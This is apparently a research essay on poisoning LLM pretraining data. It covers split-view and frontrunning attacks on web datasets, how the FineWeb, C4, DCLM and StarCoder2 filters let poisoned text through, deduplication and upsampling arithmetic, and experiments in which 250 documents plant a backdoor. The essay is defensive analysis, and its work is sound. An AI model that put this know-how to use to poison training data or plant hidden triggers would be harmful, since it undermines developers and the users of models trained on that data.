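Deleting a planted comment does not change a snapshot that already contains it, but a later capture may still keep the comment out of the training data. Olmo 3's pipeline keeps only the newest of several near-copies of a page. If the crawler returns after the comment is deleted but before the cut-off, the clean copy may replace the poisoned one, provided the two are similar enough for the pipeline to match. The same rule may also replace an older clean copy with a recent one that contains a planted comment.

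### Datasets that change after someone has checked them

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) gave the first full account of these timing problems. It describes two weaknesses, each arising from a different way of distributing a dataset.

Some datasets contain only a list of web addresses, usually of images, with a caption or label for each. Everyone who uses the dataset has to download the images again, and by then an address may lead to something different from what the maintainer saw. Split-view poisoning is an attack that exploits this difference. An attacker can carry it out without breaking into a website, by buying domain names that expired when their owners stopped paying for them. In 2022, $1,000 would have bought control over at least 0.02 to 0.79 per cent of the images in each of ten datasets. Older datasets were generally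 more exposed because more of their domains had expired.

This weakness matters less for text from Common Crawl, which distributes the stored pages themselves. All users of a snapshot receive the same copy, even if the live page has since changed.

Stored copies are also vulnerable to what Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning, in which an attacker times an edit to be present when a snapshot is taken. Wikipedia's volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes, so a snapshot will rarely capture an edit made at a random time. If a false edit lasts five minutes and the snapshot reads each article once in thirty days, the chance is about 1 in 8,600. But Wikipedia's snapshots followed a predictable schedule, so an attacker could have made the edit just before the snapshot reached the article. Volunteers would still have undone the edit on the live site, but it would have remained in the snapshot.

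The researchers estimate that up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia could have been poisoned in this way. Wikipedia makes up a small share of Olmo 3's documents, so that would be only about 0.004 per cent of the total, but in a pool of some 10 billion documents it comes to more than 400,000. Nobody could alter so many articles without attracting attention, so the 6.5 per cent is better understood as the share of Wikipedia that is exposed than as a forecast of what an attacker would achieve. Even a tiny fraction of those 400,000 documents would exceed the 250 used in the backdoor experiment by Souly and colleagues.

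Carlini and colleagues propose that maintainers defend against split-view poisoning by publishing a cryptographic hash of every item, a short code that changes if the content does. The download program can then reject anything that no longer matches, but it will also reject items with harmless changes, such as an image that a website has resized or saved in another format. To defend against frontrunning, they propose that maintainers either snapshot articles in a random order or hold back recent edits for a while and apply any corrections from trusted moderators before releasing the data.

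The researchers informed the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six now follow their recommendation for integrity checks. They also supplied a patch that lets the most popular download program run these checks, and told Wikipedia about the problem with its snapshots.

These defences do not transfer easily to a general web crawl. A hash confirms that the user received what the crawler stored, but this does not help if the crawler stored the planted text. The web also has no shared record of comments that site owners have deleted. A developer could imitate the delay by keeping only text that appears again in a later snapshot, but this would also discard every good page the crawler had not yet revisited.

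## What do filters remove, and what do they let through?

Once a crawler has stored a page, the curation pipeline determines whether its text can reach a training run. Developers design these pipelines to make models more capable, and test them by training models on the filtered text and measuring how well they perform. In *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues describe training more than 70 small models to compare versions of their data. They added a step to FineWeb's pipeline if models trained on the filtered text scored better on standard tests of knowledge and common sense. They would have added a filter against false statements only if it also raised those scores.

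### Extraction and language

Text extractors select mainly by structure, keeping blocks of prose and discarding blocks that look like menus or lists of links. The choice of extractor affects the finished model. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind the DCLM dataset, compared two dedicated extractors with the plain-text version that Common Crawl supplies. Models trained on the extractors' output scored 24.1 and 24.5, while a model trained on Common Crawl's text scored 20.7, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect answers.

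Text extraction alone can remove some junk. Iocaine, a tarpit, serves pages of titles and links with no articles. When Zhang and colleagues ran 2,000 of these pages through the extractor that FineWeb uses, the median page yielded no text. DCLM's extractor got about 1,050 characters from the median page.

FineWeb's language filter keeps a document if a classifier scores it at least 0.65 for English. The classifier recognises the words and letter patterns of a language, so the text doesn't have to make sense. The one Nepenthes page that turned up in FineWeb was nonsense and scored 0.985.

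### Rules that count things

FineWeb's pipeline takes its first set of rules from MassiveText, an earlier dataset. These rules count words, symbols and repetitions, and check for very common words such as "the" and "of", which a bare list of keywords usually lacks. A second set comes from C4, whose rules drop very short documents, placeholder text and lines that do not end like a sentence. Penedo and colleagues found that this last rule improved their models more than any other C4 rule, but it also removed about 30 per cent of all tokens. They left it out and kept the other C4 rules, which together removed about 7 per cent.

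They developed a third set of rules themselves. They computed more than 50 statistics for the documents in two versions of an old snapshot, one of which produced clearly better models. Where a range of values was more common in the worse version, they set a cut-off, which gave them 16 candidate rules. After training models on the output of each, they kept three, which deal with punctuation, repeated lines and very short lines. Together, these removed about 22 per cent of tokens and raised the average test score by about 1 per cent.

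A rule of this kind works on average, because documents with the layout it rejects are more often bad than good. It may reject a perfectly sound price list or poem, and it will let through a tidy page of invented history.

### Classifiers that score quality

Trained classifiers learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Li and colleagues compared several ways of scoring documents, including one that asks a language model whether a document is helpful. A classifier called fastText, one of the simplest methods, worked best. They trained it on about 400,000 documents. Half were random web pages, and the other half, used as examples of good text, were instructions with answers and highly rated posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. DCLM keeps the 10% of documents that most resemble the good examples.

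In outline, the classifier computes

score = σ( w · (1/n) · Σ vᵢ )

Each vᵢ is a list of numbers the classifier learned for one word or one pair of neighbouring words, n is the number of these words and pairs in the document, w is a set of learned weights, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The classifier averages over the whole document and ignores word order beyond neighbouring pairs. If the beekeeping club's 600-word page names the wrong month for feeding the hives, the error changes one word and two pairs out of about 1,200 terms, so the score hardly moves.

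FineWeb-Edu is a stricter selection from FineWeb, based on ratings from a larger model. Penedo and colleagues had Llama 3 rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value at the primary and middle school level. They trained a much smaller model to predict these ratings and kept pages that scored at least 3, reducing 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. Olmo 3's classifier is closer to DCLM's and was trained on many of the same examples.

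"Quality" in these pipelines means usefulness for training, which people are not especially good at recognising. Li and colleagues found that human judgements of quality had only limited value for selecting training data. Truth is a different property from usefulness, so there is little reason to expect quality scores to track it.

### Text with deliberate errors

The data-poisoning service Poison Fountain can be used to test what filters remove, because it generates fluent text and code with errors built in. Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 of its responses in August 2026, of which 968 were text and 1,003 were code. Three annotators checked a sample of 322 and found at least one defect in 68 per cent. Some documents stated invented facts, and many more contained incoherent logic.

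The researchers ran the text, the raw Common Crawl pages, tarpit output and other genuine text through the same three reconstructed pipelines. The table shows the share of each that survived.

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes, imitating web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Raw Common Crawl pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
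| Documents from FineWeb | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

It is tempting to read this as two pipelines that prefer poison to ordinary pages and one that detects it. Neither reading is right.

DCLM's 0.1 per cent represents about one surviving document out of 968. With so small a count, the true rate could be as high as about 0.6 per cent, and the rate for raw pages falls well within that range. The pipeline also discarded 99.8 per cent of the genuine technical documentation and nearly 99 per cent of the documents that FineWeb's developers had already selected. Because it removes almost everything, its removal of almost all the poison doesn't show whether it can distinguish poison from other text.

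Better evidence on this point comes from a test in which Zhang and colleagues applied DCLM's classifier directly, without the earlier steps. It scored 42.6 per cent of Poison Fountain text above the threshold for keeping a document, against 11.2 per cent of real English pages from the raw crawl. It also scored 89.7 per cent of Iocaine's output above the threshold, though the language check and the rules would normally have removed that text first. The low survival under DCLM therefore owes little to the classifier, which on its own would have kept Poison Fountain text at almost four times the rate of real pages.

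I would also be careful with the 0.2 per cent for raw pages.

Li and colleagues reduced 240 trillion tokens to 3.8 trillion, or about 1.6 per cent. The eightfold gap between that share and the reconstruction's suggests that the reconstruction is stricter than the original, although the first figure counts tokens from the web of 2022 and the second counts documents from the web of 2026. The other reconstructions aren't exact either, since the one for FineWeb rejected 15 per cent of FineWeb's own documents.

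### Number and share

Survival rates answer two separate questions. The absolute rate determines how many poisoned documents remain. The rate relative to ordinary text determines what share of the dataset they make up. As long as poison is rare,

share after filtering ≈ share before × (survival of poison ÷ survival of ordinary text)

Take an invented crawl with 10,000 Poison Fountain documents among a billion ordinary pages, and apply the measured rates.

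| | Poisoned documents | Ordinary documents | Poisoned share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 10,000 | 1 billion | 1 in 100,000 |
| After FineWeb's pipeline | 1,300 | 87 million | 1 in 67,000 |
| After C4's pipeline | 5,080 | 153 million | 1 in 30,000 |
| After DCLM's pipeline | about 10 | about 2 million | about 1 in 200,000 |

FineWeb's pipeline removes 87 per cent of the poison, but poison makes up a larger share of the filtered dataset than of the raw crawl. Whether the amount of poison or its share matters more depends on the attack. For backdoors, experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that the number of poisoned documents matters more, and by that measure even a crude pipeline gives some protection.

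The language check explains the rise in share. Only 28.1 per cent of the raw crawl is English, while Poison Fountain's text is almost all English, so the check removes most ordinary pages but keeps most of the poison. Among raw pages that pass the check, 33.2 per cent survive FineWeb's pipeline and 46.8 per cent survive C4's. Poison Fountain text survives much less often than those pages under FineWeb (13.0 per cent) and slightly more often under C4 (50.8 per cent).

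Both comparisons are correct. A developer can use the comparison with all raw pages to see how concentrated the poison will be in the finished English dataset, but the comparison with English pages is the fairer test of whether the remaining filters distinguish poison from other text.

FineWeb's pipeline keeps Poison Fountain text less than half as often as other English pages, but 97.2 per cent of the removals come from a single rule about the surface form of words. That rule removes genuine technical documentation at least as often. The pipeline kept 1.6 per cent of the Poison Fountain text written in the style of technical documentation and only 0.3 per cent of the genuine documentation. Of the 158 text documents that the annotators had checked, 70 per cent were defective before filtering. Filtering left 27 of them, of which 23, or 85 per cent, were defective. The sample is too small to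 show that filtering increased the share of defective documents, but it gives no sign of a decrease.

The clearest result is for code, where Poison Fountain's output survived filtering almost as often as ordinary code. Zhang and colleagues used the pipeline of StarCoder2, a programming model. The pipeline removes near-copies, machine-generated files, and files with very long lines or odd proportions of symbols. It kept 93.6 per cent of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0 per cent of ordinary code from GitHub. Among the checked files, the defective share was 66.5 per cent before filtering and 65.2 per cent after. These rates apply only if someone puts the code into public repositories, because StarCoder2's data comes from there and not from web pages.

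All these filters judge the form of a document. None of them checks whether what it says is true or whether its code works.

### Attacks from the research literature

Poison Fountain's effect on models is unknown, so the researchers repeated the test with three published attacks that do change models. One puts a rare word into film reviews as a trigger, one teaches a model to suggest insecure code, and one plants a trigger that makes an assistant answer harmful requests. Each poisoned document had a clean original, so this comparison is better controlled than the one with the raw crawl.

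The survival rates of the poisoned and clean versions never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points, and sometimes the poisoned version survived more often. Adding the trigger word to the reviews did not change their survival rate in any of the three text pipelines. It lowered survival by 3.4 points when the researchers applied a series of individual filters, entirely because of a perplexity filter. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text (it is e raised to the power of the average loss), and a rare word in the middle of a sentence raises it. The pipelines tested here do not use a perplexity filter, and one would not have helped against Poison Fountain, whose text had a lower median perplexity than FineWeb's (31 against 42).

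These attacks targeted review classifiers, code models and assistants in later training, and none was designed to pass through a web crawl. A gap of 6.4 points would also be large if only a tenth of clean documents survived filtering. Still, nothing in the results suggests that the filters react to the poison itself.

Quality filters can flag poison that reads badly. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2025) crafted training texts that would let a dataset's owner show later that a model had trained on the dataset. They did not try to disguise the texts, and an off-the-shelf quality classifier rated all of them low quality. They expect that further work could make such texts harder to spot.

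### Rewriting before training

Rewording by a language model is harder for a planted text to survive than any filter, because it replaces the original wording. Graf and colleagues tested three kinds of backdoor as well as the planted claims. For each kind, they added the texts to between 257 and 310 documents that had already passed the filters, then had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

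| Kind of poison | What had to survive | Documents in which it did |
|---|---|---|
| Garbled output after a trigger | Trigger and garbled characters | 1.2% |
| Repetition of earlier text after a trigger | The exact repetition | 1.0% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | The content of the answer | 70.0% |
| Claim that one product beats a rival | The claim | 65.3% |

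Paraphrasing changed the wording and kept the meaning, as intended, so backdoors that depend on an exact string mostly broke. In the third kind, the harmful answer usually remained without its trigger. A model might still learn something undesirable from that answer, but ordinary testing would be more likely to find this than a hidden backdoor.

The 65.3 per cent survival rate covers only planted claims, and the test did not measure how many true statements survive the same rewriting. If the paraphraser also loses a third of those, rewriting does not change the share of planted claims in the data. It may even help planted claims pass a later quality filter, because it can turn a clumsy comment into encyclopedic prose. The result also comes from only one model and one prompt. A developer could ask the rewriting model to leave out doubtful claims, but this would work only if the model could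 recognise them.

Rewriting can also bring in user-written text. In the second stage of Olmo 3's training, 5.9 billion of the 100 billion tokens came from *Reddit To Flashcards*. Ettinger and colleagues list it as synthetic questions and answers, and judging by its name, it started out as Reddit posts.

### What developers could add, and what it would cost

Graf and colleagues propose three changes to pipelines but did not test them. The most direct is to delete comments before extraction, or to hold them to a stricter standard than the rest of the page. If developers extended deletion to forums, they would lose much useful text, because people there answer one another's questions in plain language. DCLM's developers trained its classifier partly on forum posts as examples of good text.

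Their second proposal is to give less weight to pages on which anyone can post without an account. More generally, a developer can judge a text by its source without judging whether it is true. Zhang and colleagues suggest using public disclosures of poisoning sites for this, but that would have missed most of the tool output they found in the archive, because 88.5 per cent of it came from the Iocaine developer's two undisclosed sites. Filtering by reputation instead can make models worse. When Li and colleagues kept only the top 20 per cent of documents by PageRank, their models scored 26.1, compared with 27.5 without that filter.

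The third proposal is to compare snapshots and treat a page as riskier if new comments have appeared since the last crawl. An experiment with FineWeb gives some indirect support for the idea that lasting text is better. Penedo and colleagues took a 2013 snapshot and removed every document that resembled one in a later snapshot. Models trained on the remaining tenth performed worse than models trained on the removed text. But most new comments are harmless, and a planted comment that nobody deletes will eventually look as stable as the article above it.

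Checking the content itself would address the problem most directly, but so far it works poorly. Zhang and colleagues gave six language models the same instructions as their human annotators. The models' agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The human annotators reached 0.92 among themselves on a similar measure. The models were weakest on errors that a reader can spot only by reading the whole document. None of the six was the strongest model available in 2026. A stronger one would probably do better, but a developer would have to pay to run it on billions of documents. Even the small classifier behind FineWeb-Edu took 6,000 hours of processor time.

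Automatic checks on code did no better. A program that checked the names in code against a list of known names flagged 61.5 per cent of genuine names as invented, because no such list is complete. Running the code would be a stronger test, but much of the code on the web is in fragments that do not run on their own.

All of this is harder because poisoned documents are rare. A hypothetical detector far better than any of these might catch 90 per cent of poisoned documents and wrongly flag only 1 per cent of good ones. In a pool of 10 billion documents, 10,000 of them poisoned, it would remove 9,000 poisoned documents and about 100 million good ones. A developer might accept that loss, since pipelines already discard far more for weaker reasons. The remaining 1,000 poisoned documents would still be four times the 250 that were enough for a backdoor.

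Developers could also concentrate their checks on subjects where false claims do the most harm, such as medicine or elections. Olmo 3's pipeline already sorts web pages into 24 topics and handles quality separately within each. This would help mainly against planted claims, because a backdoor can sit in a page on any subject. A stricter filter on one topic could also backfire if it judges only form, since well-written planted pages may pass more often than genuine but untidy ones. The total amount of poison on that topic would then fall, but its share of the remaining pages on the topic would rise.

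## How often does a surviving document appear in one training run?

A document that survives curation may appear in a training run many times, once or not at all, depending on four settings. The token budget is the amount of text the run will train on, and source weights divide this budget among web pages, code, academic papers and other sources. Upsampling deliberately repeats some documents, usually those with high quality ratings. The number of passes is how many times the run goes through the finished mix.

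In practice a developer can state most of this in a few lines. OLMo-core's *Data Mixing*, a guide to the code behind the Olmo models, gives an example with a budget of a billion tokens. One source has a target share of 30 per cent and a limit of 1.5 repetitions, so it must hold at least 200 million tokens to supply its 300 million. For any group of documents that the run treats alike,

expected appearances = (token budget × the group's share of the mix ÷ tokens in the group) × passes

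Finding a planted text in a candidate pool therefore doesn't show that a model trained on that text. The description of the Allen Institute for AI's *Dolma 3 Pool* begins with a warning that the pool predates upsampling and mixing, and directs readers to a separate dataset for Olmo 3's actual training data.

### Source weights in Olmo 3

Dividing the tokens in Olmo 3's mix by the tokens in its pool gives the average number of appearances for each source.

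| Source | Tokens in pool | Tokens in mix | Average appearances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 0.83 |
| Program code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 3.0 |
| Mathematics web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 4.5 |
| arXiv papers | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.68 |

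An average token of mathematics text appears eight times as often as an average token of general web text. Wikipedia has no special weighting at this stage, and about a third of it is left out of the training mix.

These averages are calculated from token counts. A typical web document probably appears less often, because long documents seem to be overrepresented in the mix, where listed web documents average about 1,430 tokens, compared with 840 in the pool. The document counts probably include repeats, in which case the average is 3.15 ÷ 9.67, or about 0.33 appearances per web document.

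The developers set the weights by training many tiny models of 30 million parameters, each on a different mixture, and fitting equations that predict test performance from the mixture. They then searched for the mixture with the best predicted average performance, limiting repetition of any source or topic to about four to seven times.

Small changes in this procedure can greatly change how often a document appears. *Olmix* (2026), the paper on the method, compares the natural shares of its sources with their shares in two optimised mixtures. Papers from arXiv make up 0.33 per cent of the natural distribution, 3.7 per cent of the first mixture and 2.3 per cent of the second. PDFs on fashion and beauty fall from 0.0089 per cent to 0.0003 per cent in the first and 0.0043 per cent in the second. With equal training budgets, a fashion PDF would appear about 14 times as often in a run on the second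 mixture as in a run on the first.

### A low-rated and a high-rated document

Within each of its 24 web topics, Olmo 3 draws documents according to their quality rating. Ettinger and colleagues discard the lowest 40 per cent and let the number of repetitions rise with quality along a curve:

f(x) = C · (x − 0.4)^p · e^(λ(x − 0.4)) for x ≥ 0.4, and 0 below

Here x is the document's quality rank within its topic, from 0 to 1, and f(x) is its expected number of appearances. A program sets C, p and λ so that the area under the curve equals the topic's average number of appearances and the top 5 per cent of documents appear at most seven times on average. The curve must also be convex, so its slope never decreases as quality rises.

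More than one curve can meet these conditions. The table compares a straight line (p = 1, λ = 0, C = 3.08) with a steep curve that reaches the limit of seven, both for a topic with the overall web average of 0.55.

| Quality rank within the topic | Straight line | Steep curve |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest 40% | 0 | 0 |
| 40–45% | 0.08 | practically 0 |
| 70–75% | 1.0 | 0.02 |
| 90–95% | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 95–100% | 1.8 | 7 |

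A document in the bottom 40 per cent never appears, and one in the top 5 per cent appears between 1.8 and 7 times on average. The lower figure comes from a straight line, and any convex curve gives the top group at least as many appearances. The expected number for a fairly good document is much less certain, ranging from almost zero to one.

The number of appearances also depends on the topic, because the optimised mix gives much more weight to science and software. If a topic's documents average 2 appearances, even the straight line gives the best ones 6.4 and gives 3.6 to those between 70 and 75 per cent. The program that sorts pages by topic also makes mistakes. In a test on 20,000 labelled pages, it put about one in five pages on homes and hobbies under another topic. The beekeeping club's page could therefore be competing with pages on gardening or industrial machinery.

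Developers limit repetition because too much wastes training and can harm the model. Hernandez and colleagues found in 2022 that repeating a small part of the data makes a model worse at predicting new text, and that the damage is greatest at intermediate rates of repetition. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) argues that developers have used up the best public text and now have to train on some of it more than once. Ettinger and colleagues compared their curve with simpler rules that keep only the best 5 to 50 per cent of documents and repeat them equally. In small test models, the curve gave better results than any of these rules on questions, mathematics and code.

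### More than one pass

Models trained on the same collection can differ in how often a document appears in their training. Ai2's *OLMo 2 32B* describes three models trained on one collection of 3.9 trillion tokens. The 7-billion-parameter model made one pass over it, the 13-billion model about 1.3 and the 32-billion model about 1.5. Each model trained on every document at least once, and the largest trained on about half of them a second time.

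A training run can also end before it reaches every document. Training of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model stopped after 5.5 trillion of the 5.93 trillion tokens in the planned pass. If the order was random, a document that appeared once in the mix had about a 7 per cent chance of being missed. The 7-billion-parameter model completed the pass.

### How deduplication finds copies

A program can easily find exact copies by hashing each document's text and looking for matching hashes. Olmo 3's pipeline removed exact copies this way within each of the 104 snapshots and then across all of them, keeping one arbitrary copy each time.

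Near-copies need a method that tolerates small differences. FineWeb and Olmo 3 both use MinHash. In FineWeb's version, as Penedo and colleagues describe it, the program first breaks each document into all its runs of five consecutive words. The similarity of two documents is the number of runs they share divided by the number of distinct runs in both:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Comparing every pair of documents directly would take far too long. The program instead applies 112 different hash functions to the runs in each document and keeps only the smallest value from each function. For any one function, the chance that two documents have the same smallest value is about J. The program sorts the 112 values into 14 buckets of eight and treats two documents as copies if all eight values in any bucket agree. The chance of this is

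P(match) = 1 − (1 − J⁸)¹⁴

which comes to 5 per cent for documents that are half alike, 77 per cent at a similarity of 0.75, and more than 99.9 per cent at 0.9. The program then joins the matches into clusters, so that if A matches C and B matches C, all three belong together, and keeps one document at random from each cluster.

If a 37-word comment is added to the end of a 600-word article, the versions with and without the comment share 596 of 633 five-word runs, a similarity of 0.94. The deduplication program will almost certainly treat them as copies and keep only one, which FineWeb picks at random.

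Olmo 3's version targets a similarity of 0.80 and then checks suspected copies by comparing their text. But the developers split the 12.7 billion remaining documents into 32 parts to make the job manageable, and searched each part separately. If they assigned documents at random, ten near-copies would land in about nine different parts, so about nine would remain. A page that a thousand websites had copied with their own headers and footers could leave up to 32 near-copies in the pool. This does not apply to exact copies, which the developers had already removed across the whole collection.

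### Within one snapshot or across all of them

FineWeb's developers first removed near-copies across all 96 of their snapshots, working from newest to oldest. This removed up to 90 per cent of the data in the oldest snapshots and left 4 trillion tokens in total, but models trained on the result were hardly better than models trained without any deduplication. Deduplicating each snapshot separately left 20 trillion tokens and gave clearly better models. The developers attribute the benefit of deduplication to removing huge clusters with hundreds of thousands of copies, and say that removing the few dozen copies that a good page collects over the years can do harm.

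A page stored in ten snapshots can stay in the pool up to ten times if each snapshot is deduplicated separately, but only once if all the snapshots are deduplicated together. A planted comment that nobody deletes could therefore gain a copy in a dataset like FineWeb, which deduplicates each snapshot separately, with each new crawl.

Global deduplication doesn't always reduce exposure, because it also shrinks the pool. A run that draws 4 trillion tokens evenly would use all of the smaller pool but only a fifth of the larger one.

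| Page stored in | Expected appearances, separate deduplication | Expected appearances, global deduplication |
|---|---|---|
| One snapshot | 0.2 | 1 |
| Ten snapshots | up to 2 | 1 |

Global deduplication halves the number of appearances for the page with ten copies but raises it fivefold for the page with one copy. Something similar happened with Pythia, a family of research models with two versions, one trained on a deduplicated dataset. As *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) points out, deduplication left about 207 billion tokens, but the developers still trained for about 300 billion. Each remaining document therefore appeared about 1.45 times on average.

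Some developers count a document's copies before removing them, then use the count to decide how often the remaining document should appear. *FineWeb2* (2025) does this for many languages. *K2-V2* (2025), which describes an open model from the LLM360 project, treats copying as an indirect sign of quality and sets fixed weights.

| Copies found | Weight in K2-V2 |
|---|---|
| 2 to 5 | 3 |
| Up to 100 | 5 |
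| 101 to 1,000 | 8 |
| More than 1,000 | 10 |

Olmo 3's developers also regard a high number of copies as a weak sign of quality, but they discarded that information and relied on their classifier. A widely copied page with a low classifier rating would get the highest weight in K2-V2 but be removed from Olmo 3. Such pages are rare, though. Web documents with more than 1,000 copies make up only 0.004 per cent of K2-V2's mix, even after the tenfold weighting.

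### Copies and shared patterns

A campaign may publish one text in many places or many different texts with the same message. Deduplication works against the repeated text, but it has little effect on different texts that share only a claim or a trigger.

Comments fall between these cases. If the same 37-word comment appears under two unrelated 600-word articles, the pages share only 33 of about 1,230 distinct five-word runs, a similarity of 0.03, and MinHash has almost no chance of matching them. This explains why document-level deduplication made no difference to the comments that Graf and colleagues tested.

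Some pipelines also look for repeated passages inside documents. Lee and colleagues had shown by 2022 that removing these passages makes models less likely to reproduce their training data verbatim and makes training more efficient. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that most existing pipelines still deduplicate only whole documents. Olmo 3's pipeline does remove repeated passages, but Ettinger and colleagues write in the main text that at least one copy of each remains, and in the appendix that the program removes every occurrence. Under either description, it removes only long passages with the same wording.

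No step in these pipelines checks for shared meaning. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* lists what typically remains after aggressive deduplication: near-copies, reworded templates and pages that repeat one another's content. Most of this is harmless. Thousands of sites explain how to boil an egg, and a model learns the method partly because they give the same instructions in different words. Removing every text with a familiar message would also remove much of the varied repetition that helps models learn facts.

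The number of documents left after deduplication can therefore greatly understate how often a model is trained on a pattern. For example, the 564 distinct documents that Zhang and colleagues found in Common Crawl came from only three addresses. Differently worded pages like these count as repeated exposure only if they share something that the model can learn.

### One campaign in two runs

Suppose a campaign has 300 different documents in a pool like Olmo 3's. The quality classifier ranks 100 in the lowest 40 per cent, 180 between the 70th and 75th percentiles, and 20 in the top 5 per cent. Two developers each draw 4.5 trillion tokens from this pool. Run A uses the best 30 per cent of documents and repeats them 1.8 times on average. Run B uses the best 10 per cent and repeats them 5.6 times. Ettinger and colleagues tested both rules against their curve.

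| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Planted documents drawn | 200 | 20 |
| Average appearances of each | 1.8 | 5.6 |
| Total exposures | 360 | 112 |

Run A has more than three times as many exposures as run B, although both have the same campaign, snapshots, filters and budget. The gap depends on how the classifier happened to rate the documents. If 40 of the 180 middling documents had reached the top 5 per cent, run A would still have 360 exposures and run B would have 336.

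Run A trains on 200 different texts about twice each, and run B trains on 20 texts between five and six times each. The two runs might have different effects even if their totals matched. Chang and colleagues found that a model gains more at first from exact repeats but loses those gains faster. For the same reason, it would be too simple to compare the totals of 360 and 112 directly with the 250 documents in the backdoor experiment by Souly and colleagues.

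### Early and late in training

Seven appearances of a document are spread far apart in a training run. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model took about 1.4 million pretraining steps, so a document that appears seven times in random order comes up about once every 200,000 steps. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, the exposures were only a hundred steps apart, and the model still forgot some of what it had learned from one exposure before the next.

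What a model learns early has more time to fade, but a late document moves the parameters less because the size of each training step, η in the update rule, shrinks as pretraining goes on. For the 7-billion model, η rose to its peak over the first 2,000 steps and then fell to a tenth of that by the end.

Souly and colleagues directly tested the placement of poisoned examples, though in fine-tuning, a later and much shorter stage than pretraining. Their attack worked best when they spread the examples evenly. Placing them at the end worked about as well with enough examples, such as 100, while placing them at the start mostly failed. In one comparison, however, 20 examples had an effect at the start and none at the end, which surprised the researchers. A web campaign can't control the order, but its documents will usually be spread through pretraining because developers mix their data.

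Each document carries more weight in midtraining, the 100-billion-token stage that follows Olmo 3's pretraining. A document of 840 tokens makes up about one part in 119 million of this stage, 59 times its share of the pretraining mix. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the step size also started midtraining at about seven times its final pretraining value, then fell to zero.

The developers drew 22.4 billion tokens from a selection of high-quality ordinary web pages totalling 1.32 trillion, so a document in that selection had about a 1.7 per cent chance of appearing. If all 300 documents in the example above had been in it, about five would have appeared. The developers used almost all of a much smaller crawl of science and technology pages, 4.99 billion of its 5.21 billion tokens.

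The developers used GPT-4o mini to turn Reddit posts and comments from academic forums into multiple-choice questions, and included 27 per cent of the result in this stage. They also included 71 per cent of the questions that another model generated from Wikipedia passages.

OLMo 2, the previous generation, repeated some material late in training. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), data from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, appeared twice in a late-stage mix of 100 billion tokens and four times in one of 300 billion. The larger mix also included its Wikipedia data four times, so a false sentence in that data would have appeared four times in the last stage before post-training. By contrast, about a third of Wikipedia's text never appeared in Olmo 3's pretraining.

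## How many poisoned documents does it take to plant a backdoor?

Even a few hundred exposures are a tiny part of a training run on trillions of tokens. Researchers who studied poisoned pretraining before 2025 therefore expressed the amount of poison an attacker needs as a share of the training data. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), for example, let the attacker control 0.1 per cent of it.

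If an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data, large models are well protected, because developers train them on more text. A common rule of thumb, known as Chinchilla-optimal, is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, poisoning 0.1 per cent of the data with documents of 1,680 tokens each would take about 7,100 documents for a model with 600 million parameters and about 155,000 for one with 13 billion. For the larger Olmo 3 model, trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, it would take more than three million.

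The 2024 experiments could not test this assumption. They trained models of every size on the same number of tokens, so the number of poisoned documents and their share of the data always changed together. Souly and colleagues designed their experiments to vary the two independently.

### Seventy-two models

The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, which gave eight combinations of model size and data amount. They trained each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents placed at random positions in the data, and repeated every run with three different random seeds, for a total of 72 models (8 × 3 × 3).

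The backdoor was a simple one, meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally without it. The researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas many other backdoors show up only after a model learns to follow instructions.

The researchers measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when the tokens of a text are hard to predict. If every token in an output had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. They had each model continue 300 ordinary passages, both with and without the trigger, and compared the average perplexity of the two sets of outputs. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack, because at that level the text had visibly broken down.

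The attack failed at every model size with 100 documents but worked at every size with 250, where perplexity rose by more than 200. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, published charts that also show when the backdoor appeared. The table gives approximate readings from those charts for the runs with 250 documents and 20 tokens per parameter.

| Model | Effect begins after | Poisoned documents seen by then | Perplexity increase at the end |
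|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 75% of training | 190 | 240 |
| 2 billion | 45% | 110 | 410–520 |
| 7 and 13 billion | 55–60% | 140–150 | 400–500 |

The failure with 100 documents fits these readings, since no model in the table had begun to respond by its hundredth poisoned document. The researchers tested no number between 100 and 250, so 250 is not a measured minimum, and around 150 or 200 might have been enough for the larger models. With 500 documents, the curves for all four model sizes rose at about the same stage of training and ended close together, with increases of roughly 355 to 460.

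### The share of the data

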